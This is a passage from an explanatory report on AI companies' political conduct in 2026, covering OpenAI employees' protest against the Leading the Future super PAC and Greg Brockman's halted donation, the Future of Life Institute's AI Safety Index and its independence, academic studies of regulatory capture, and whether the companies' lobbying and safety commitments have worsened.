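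It is therefore inaccurate to call Leading the Future "OpenAI's super PAC" or to suggest that Brockman's donation was the only link between them. OpenAI is responsible for Lehane's advice, since he was running its policy work at the time, and for leaving that advice out of the June 1 statement. The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI was responsible for the network's advertisements or for the fake accounts run by a Build American AI vendor.

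### The employees' protest

In the spring of 2026, employees complained to OpenAI's global affairs team about its links to the network and about some of the company's policy work. One employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane to clarify the relationship at a tense meeting in May. Employees were also disappointed that OpenAI had supported SB 3444, the Illinois bill with a liability shield. OpenAI disavowed the shield in May.

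On June 1, OpenAI's Jason Kwon previewed the company's statement to staff, according to internal Slack messages reported in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely 2026, Semafor). Some employees were pleased. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher, said he was happy with the statement and disliked much of what he had heard about the network. Shantanu Jain, another researcher, said employees could now show the statement to congressional staff.

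A super PAC backed by tech workers and unions launched in June to counter the industry's election money (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). By mid-July, seven current OpenAI employees, including Wolfe, had given it more than $215,000 (Fearn, 2026, *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*).

| Recipient | Amount | Donors linked to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $25 million | Greg and Anna Brockman |
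| Guardrails Alliance | More than $215,000 | Seven employees |
| Dream NYC, a super PAC that supported Bores | $200,000 | One employee |
| Campaigns of Bores, Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel | About $220,000 | People who listed OpenAI as their employer |

Gifts to the other side total about one-fortieth of what the Brockmans gave. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer, gave at least $428,000, roughly two-thirds of that total. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could be wasted unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

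The protest involved more than one donor, but the number was still small. *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* (Pho and Waldron, 2026), published by Mission Local, describes a split between Brockman and his top-donating employees. Mission Local counted 16 OpenAI employees who gave directly to Bores and 17 who gave to Wiener, the author of California's AI safety bills. Brockman is the only person at OpenAI listed as a donor to Leading the Future in Transformer's table of federal filings.

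Sneha Revanur of Encode gave OpenAI some credit, saying the donations suggested that employees felt able to "flatly oppose the actions of their leaders".

### Why Brockman stopped giving

Leading the Future told the New York Times in February that the Brockmans' second $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. It had not arrived by the end of the second quarter. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes a Slack message Brockman sent to staff ten days after the June 1 statement. "I feel terrible about the fact that LTF keeps reflecting on the company," he wrote, adding that it had become a distraction for people there. He said he and his wife "have no plans to donate more at this time".

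Yildirim also quotes Brockman as saying in the message that he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He may have meant changing the network's behavior, which would suggest he thought he had some influence over it, or only repairing the damage to OpenAI.

Brockman never announced the decision publicly. The Times reported it on September 30, more than three months after he told staff, and his representative declined to comment. Guardrails Alliance said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had changed his mind.

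Employees very likely influenced Brockman, since he mentioned the effect on them. But Lovely's headline claim that they "forced" him to back down is stronger than the evidence. The first deadline had passed before the May meeting, so he may already have had doubts, or the payment may have been late. He was also unhappy with some of the network's spending, and journalists had just exposed several of its hidden campaigns. He did not say in his message how much any of these mattered.

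OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, and in September about 100 Democratic campaign staffers urged their party to reject the network's money. These events came too late to explain what he wrote in June, but they may have made it harder for him to change his mind again.

### Staff at the other companies

The largest joint action by lab employees was *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement published on July 28. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". News reports often called it a demand for a slowdown, which would have gone further. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had talked to "don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*).

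On the first day the statement had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026) in *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison gives a later total of 1,324.

Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed the statement, so it was hardly a revolt. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Even so, 267 of the first signatories, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous. Some may have wanted to avoid publicity, but that is a high share for a statement their own bosses supported.

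An earlier letter put employees more clearly at odds with their companies. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees called for limits on military AI while both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept a Pentagon arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The employees accused officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Signing together made it harder for either company to claim that its rival's staff would accept the terms.

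Anthropic's employees have had less reason to protest about elections, because the company supports the candidates many of them favor. The employees made 302 political donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. Jacob Coxon resigned to protest the building of the technology, not Anthropic's lobbying.

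Google employees also gave to candidates who wanted stricter rules. Transformer's *$274,451 in individual donations to AI-related political spending organizations* lists about $80,000 for Wiener and $74,000 for Bores. There is no known public staff protest at Google over its lobbying, or at Meta over its super PACs. Meta's case is striking because the company itself pays for the super PACs. Its employees may agree with the spending, care less about it, or have complained privately.

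### What gives employees influence, and where it stops

AI researchers are scarce, and a company that angers them may lose them to a rival. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered a job to any employee who wanted to leave, and the threat of a mass departure brought him back, according to Fortune (2023). But those employees were trying to restore an executive, and they had Microsoft's offer to fall back on. Nobody is known to have organized a similar threat over Leading the Future.

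Lovely argues in Obsolete that OpenAI was fairly open about the Hugging Face break-in because hiding it would have turned employees against the company. This is his inference, but the same concern could explain why Kwon showed staff the June statement first. It also gives executives a reason to distance the company from unpopular political work without stopping it. AI researchers may not stay scarce, however. According to the July statement, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they succeed, they would depend less on the people who now do it.

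Embarrassment seems to have mattered more in the dispute over Leading the Future. The employees could not match Brockman's money, but an OpenAI safety researcher's donation to a rival super PAC made national news. Bruce Freed of the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that studies corporate political spending, told Fearn that top executives' contributions "can pose a serious risk to a company". That risk is greater for a company preparing to go public.

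This influence has limits. Leading the Future kept the $25 million it already had, and employees had no influence over Andreessen or Horowitz. Brockman kept his power inside OpenAI, and by August he was becoming more involved at every level of the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). OpenAI also continued to oppose moratoriums on data centers and is backing a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, that will work against them from 2027, according to Yildirim.

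Employees can also leave without changing anything. Cunningham, an economic researcher, quit OpenAI after complaining that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. Kwon replied in a Slack message that OpenAI had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was "an actor in the world" as well as a research institution.

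OpenAI fired three members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026, despite their scarce skills. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and the third, Jasmine Wang, says she coined the term "pacing". OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose specific reasons.

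The three deny acting improperly. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, although he was its technical contact. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, which the company had given her for recruiting and then failed to remove when she asked. Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* says the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

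Neither side's account links the firings to Leading the Future. OpenAI may have had good grounds, since a company investigating a security breach has to control who receives the details. But employees who do not know what the three did wrong cannot tell which contacts with outsiders are still safe, and some will avoid outside contact altogether.

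## How outside observers judge the companies, and the case that conduct has worsened

Employees can see conduct that outsiders can't, but few speak publicly, so lawmakers and reporters often rely on watchdogs and academics. The best-known assessment is the AI Safety Index, whose reviewers gave no company more than a C+ in 2026. It is a better guide to safety practices than to lobbying, and its publisher is a party to the dispute. Critics also say the companies behave worse than they did a few years ago. The companies have weakened some of their promises, and OpenAI treated its critics worse in 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic now take more favorable positions on safety bills.

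### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The summer 2026 edition, the fourth, has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety covers a company's plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

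The Institute's staff collect evidence on each indicator from company documents, research papers, test results and news reports. They also survey the companies about matters that firms rarely disclose, such as how they handle whistleblowers. Five of the nine companies responded in 2026, and for the first time xAI was not among them.

Seven outside experts then read the evidence and grade each company in the areas they know. Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averages their grades within each area, then averages the six areas to get an overall score. Staff stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in, the executives' calls to pace AI that autumn or the White House accord.

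| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade, winter 2025 | C+ | C+ | C | D | D |
| Overall grade, summer 2026 | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |
| Overall score, summer 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
| Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

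OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may be very small, because a C+ starts at a score of 2.3. The Institute still gives OpenAI a C+ in one place in its text.

Three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing. The fourth covers whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic has a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share of its board. A nonprofit controls OpenAI's business. Google and Meta are ordinary for-profit companies. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024 but later told a court that it still had it.

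The Institute's staff scored the companies' whistleblowing policies on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored almost the same, so the differences in their governance grades must come mainly from their legal structures, their openness about the policies and their treatment of people who spoke up. Meta's policy scored only a little lower, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams.

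### How the Index counts lobbying

Lobbying is graded only as part of "Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations", one of ten indicators in the information-sharing area. If a reviewer weighted all ten equally, lobbying would make up one-sixtieth of a company's overall score, so a company that went from an F to an A on lobbying would gain less than 0.07 points.

The Institute's staff carried this indicator over from the winter 2025 edition and added new events to the old evidence. Of the 37 indicators, 35 came from that edition, and the two new ones concern safety incidents and military use. A change in how the Institute measures lobbying therefore can't explain any change in a company's grade between the two editions, though reviewers may have given lobbying more or less weight.

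The grading scale gives more weight to which side a company takes than to how it campaigns. A company earns an A in this area partly by advocating "stronger safety and accountability standards" and an F partly by undermining regulation. The scale does not cover whether a company names itself as a campaign's sponsor or harasses its critics. A company that secretly paid influencers to support a strict safety law could score well.

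The evidence reviewers received on political conduct was also uneven. OpenAI's sheet described Leading the Future, but Meta's did not mention the super PACs that Meta funds. OpenAI's sheet also recorded "no public stance" on California's SB 53, while the Institute says in its summary of the reviewers' comments that OpenAI opposed the bill.

On this subject, the reviewers' comments are more useful than the grades. They credited Anthropic with generally positive engagement and criticized OpenAI for changing its position on Illinois legislation within a month. One called Google "largely uncooperative on policy", in contrast to the warnings of Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. The Institute advised both OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments.

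### Whether the graders are independent

The Future of Life Institute campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. One of its seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI also subpoenaed and which receives money from the Institute. The Institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and "absence of conflicts of interest". But Revanur has a conflict when she grades OpenAI, and the Institute should have disclosed it or kept her from grading the company.

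Her influence on the result was probably limited. If all seven reviewers graded every area, and one of them marked OpenAI a full letter too low throughout, OpenAI's overall score would be about 0.14 points too low. Correcting this would raise it to 2.42, enough for a C+ but still well below Anthropic's first-place 2.66. The effect would be larger in an area with fewer graders. Outsiders can't check any of this, because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential.

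The results don't look like a campaign against OpenAI. The Institute ranks it first of the nine companies in risk assessment and gives it the same information-sharing grade as Google DeepMind. The reviewers were also harsh about Anthropic, which got the best overall grade. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its own safety policy had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The sheet on OpenAI's policy engagement leaves out the subpoenas, which the Institute could easily have used against the company.

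Averaging several reviewers' grades removes the effect of one person's grudge, but not of an outlook they share. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, publicly supported SB 1047, and David Krueger, another member, initiated a well-known statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed that statement, so some of the companies' own leaders have expressed the panel's basic concern. A reader who thinks the danger is remote could ignore the existential safety grades, which would raise the averages of all five frontier companies without changing their order.

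Two indicators also measure how a company treats the Institute, compared with one for its lobbying of governments. One of the two records whether the company answered the survey. The other records whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, labelled "FLI's" in the Institute's own sheets, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. These two indicators did little to separate the five companies, since none of their leaders signed the statement and only xAI skipped the survey.

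The best safeguard is that the Institute publishes its evidence and the companies' survey answers, so anyone can see that Meta's super PACs are missing and adjust for it. The deeper problem, which the Institute acknowledges and publication can't fix, is that companies decide what to disclose and the Institute can't verify what they say, so a careful but secretive company can look the same as a careless one.

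### AI Lab Watch and the "OpenAI Files"

AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, evaluated how the leading companies were working to prevent catastrophes. The Institute's staff drew evidence from its list of published safety research. Stein-Perlman last updated the site in September 2025, and the companies' policy positions have changed a good deal since then.

An assessment from that month would rank Anthropic first on policy, but even Anthropic then asked for little beyond transparency. No frontier company supported a law letting the government stop a release. Within a year both Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed stricter rules, so assessments of political conduct go out of date quickly.

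The "OpenAI Files", which The Midas Project published in June 2025 with the Tech Oversight Project, collects documents, public statements and former employees' accounts of OpenAI's restructuring, its leaders' honesty and its safety practices. It is especially useful because readers can trace many of its claims to a document. The archive can't show whether OpenAI is worse than its rivals, because nobody has compiled a similar one on Google or Meta. Some of its material also came from confidential conversations, which readers can't check.

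Both publishers campaign against the industry's conduct, so they had a reason to collect damaging material. But The Midas Project published the archive two months before OpenAI subpoenaed the group, so it was not retaliating for the subpoena.

### What researchers have found about influence

Academics have mostly studied how companies influence policy, not which company behaves best. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States. They asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried most about no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

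Agenda-setting was the channel the experts mentioned most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. A company sets the agenda when it persuades officials to discuss some problems rather than others, before anyone has written a bill. If hearings on AI are mainly about China, for instance, a rule on incident reports may never come up. Thirteen experts mentioned advocacy, ten influence over academic research, nine companies' control of information, seven the companies' social status, and seven the media.

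These counts reflect what informed people noticed, not how well each method worked. An expert who spends the day with congressional staff will see lobbying more often than the funding of university laboratories. The interviews also took place before the super PACs and the subpoenas. The counts are still a useful corrective to judging influence by money, because agenda-setting barely appears in lobbying disclosures.

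In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane and six co-authors (2026) listed 27 ways in which companies capture regulation and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Their examples include former policymakers who went to work for AI companies and public officials who owned shares in companies they regulated, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. This is good evidence that such practices exist, but it can't show how common they are, because journalists write about officials who join OpenAI and not about those who don't.

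*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyzed industry influence in six Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. The hearings began with Altman's call for licensing, and a later one was devoted to insiders' perspectives on the companies, so the Senate heard from critics as well as executives.

The newest study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), examined the comments that people and organizations send to federal agencies and found less industry influence than one might expect. One theory holds that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information that nobody else can match. If so, companies' comments should contain more evidence than other commenters' do.

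Tran and colleagues gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. They removed short comments, duplicates and attachments, which left 2,664. They then used AI models to find every source the comments cited, and tested the method against documents they had marked up by hand.

Businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals. In a comment of typical length, a business would cite about four sources, a trade association nearly seven, and a university or civil society group more than nine. Universities cited research papers at about eight times the rate of businesses.

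Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators. They also think the result is hard to reconcile with the industry's calls for "evidence-based policymaking". That criticism is fair where a company demands more research before any law passes. But a company may cite little because it is describing its own models, about which it knows more than has been published. Their sample also includes every kind of business, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI or Google in particular behaved.

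They found signs of a division of labor between companies and their trade associations. The associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses, which suggests that companies leave the detailed legal argument to the associations. This fits the record on state bills, where Google and Meta usually said nothing while their associations testified. A study that counted only the companies' own comments would miss much of their influence.

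### The charge that conduct has worsened

The strongest case that the companies' conduct has worsened comes from comparing it with their own earlier statements. In 2015, according to The New Yorker, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "aggressively support all regulations". He asked Congress for licensing in 2023 and argued against it two years later. In 2023 OpenAI also promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superhuman AI. The New Yorker reported that the team got between 1% and 2%, and OpenAI dissolved it in 2024.

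Critics say the companies' methods became harsher at the same time. They point to OpenAI's subpoenas, Meta's super PACs, Leading the Future's attacks on Alex Bores, and the fake accounts linked to that network. A few years earlier, nobody had reported anything similar from an AI company.

Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's Index found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as OpenAI and Meta, had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. All four had also reversed bans on military use. On the institute's web page for the Index, Russell says that companies once promised to release systems only with adequate safeguards, but that now "they're planning to release them even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so".

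Anthropic's change is the clearest. Its earlier policy committed it to stop if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. In February 2026 it replaced such commitments with recommendations for the whole industry, which it did not promise to follow alone. It now says only that it will consider a pause, and that its decision will depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI's policy also lets it adjust its requirements if a competitor acts less carefully.

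A defender could say that stopping alone does little for safety if a careless rival takes the lead, and that a conditional promise is more honest than one nobody would keep. The reviewers reply that if every company waits for the others, none will stop. Both points are reasonable, but the companies already had competitors when they made the original promises, so they could have made the defender's argument then.

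The new policies permit a company to go ahead with an unsafe release in some circumstances, but that doesn't mean it intends to, so Russell goes too far when he describes them as plans for unsafe releases. OpenAI and Anthropic held back training runs in the autumn of 2026 without waiting for their rivals to do the same. But the public can no longer count on such decisions, which is a real loss.

### Other explanations for the record

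Before 2022 no legislature was close to passing a law on general-purpose AI, so companies had no serious bill to oppose, and Altman risked nothing by promising in 2015 to support regulation. OpenAI's first known response to a serious proposal was its 2022 white paper for the European Union, which came before Altman called for licensing in his 2023 testimony. OpenAI's lobbying therefore didn't get worse after 2023. It had been milder in public than in private from the beginning, so critics who start from the 2023 testimony are using an inaccurate baseline.

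The companies have also grown very quickly, and a larger company does more of everything, including lobbying. Growth explains why there are more meetings and bigger budgets, but not why OpenAI's lawyers demanded every document Encode had about SB 53, or why contractors hid who was paying for their videos. A large company can oppose a bill under its own name, as OpenAI did in 2024.

Outsiders are also watching the companies more closely. The Midas Project began work in 2024, and the first AI Safety Index came out that November. Closer scrutiny can make conduct seem to worsen when it has not, as with OpenAI's exit agreements. Departing employees had been signing them before the public learned of them in May 2024, and OpenAI then quickly withdrew the terms. Its treatment of former employees therefore improved in 2024, but counting scandals by the date of the news story would suggest that it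 got worse.

Greater scrutiny is a weaker explanation for the subpoenas and the super PACs, because if the companies had used these methods earlier, there would very likely be a record. A nonprofit would probably have complained about a subpoena in 2022 too, and super PACs must report their donors.

The last explanation is that the companies' early promises had never been tested. A promise to pause dangerous models is easy to keep while no model is dangerous. It became hard to keep in 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos system found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. On this view, the companies' character hasn't changed. That may be true, but it is a poor defense, because people make promises so that others can rely on them when keeping them is hard. Governments relied on these promises when they accepted voluntary commitments in place of laws.

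### What has improved

Some conduct has clearly improved. OpenAI and Anthropic have dropped their restrictive exit terms, and both have published whistleblowing policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, all five frontier companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Although the frameworks have gaps, all five companies have published them.

The companies have also become more open in other ways. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google filed detailed reports on their safety practices under a voluntary G7 scheme. Those three and Meta agreed to share information about threats and flaws in their models. OpenAI regularly publishes reports on people who misuse its systems. Meta's leaders, who used to dismiss talk of catastrophic risk, have begun to take it more seriously, and the company plans to publish a description of how its models should behave.

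Krueger called the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" but welcomed their executives' first moves toward a coordinated slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic have since promised to give outside evaluators regular access.

Legal requirements and bad publicity probably explain some of the improvement. According to the Future of Life Institute, several companies expanded their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. OpenAI told the Institute in 2026 that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, although California law already required such reports. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms only after a journalist exposed them. Improvements made under pressure still count, but they could be reversed if the pressure stopped.

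### Comparing like with like

A fair comparison over time needs the same company, a similar bill and the same kind of evidence. If the companies differ, a newcomer's bad behavior can look like a decline in the whole industry. If the bills differ, a company that supports a mild law after opposing a strict one seems to have changed its mind. If the evidence differs, a leaked letter from one year is compared with a press release from another, and the leak will nearly always look worse.

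The number of bills a company faces also matters. If a company opposed the only bill it faced in 2023 and three of ten in 2026, critics could truthfully say that it opposed three times as many, even though the share it opposed fell from 100% to 30%.

The best comparison for OpenAI is between its responses to California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, two disclosure laws passed less than a year apart. OpenAI asked to be excused from SB 53 but endorsed SB 315, which is stricter. Its position therefore improved, though by then it already had to meet similar rules elsewhere. Its treatment of outside critics got worse in 2025, when it sent them subpoenas. There is no record of it doing so before, but it had also never been in a comparable lawsuit.

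Anthropic's position on bills has improved steadily, from seeking a narrower SB 1047 to asking that the government have the power to block its models. But its own safety policy has worsened, as a comparison of two versions shows.

Google opposed SB 1047 in its own name but left opposition to SB 315 to a trade association, so comparing the two can't show whether its views have changed. Its safety framework is easier to compare over time, and the reviewers found that Google had dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

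Meta's record on bills has changed little, since it registered "concerns" about SB 1047 and has no position of its own on SB 315. But its use of company money in elections is a clear escalation. Over the same period, its safety grade rose from D to D+, based on almost the same indicators.

xAI has taken too few positions on bills to compare. Its fall from D to F in the Index may partly reflect its failure to answer the survey.
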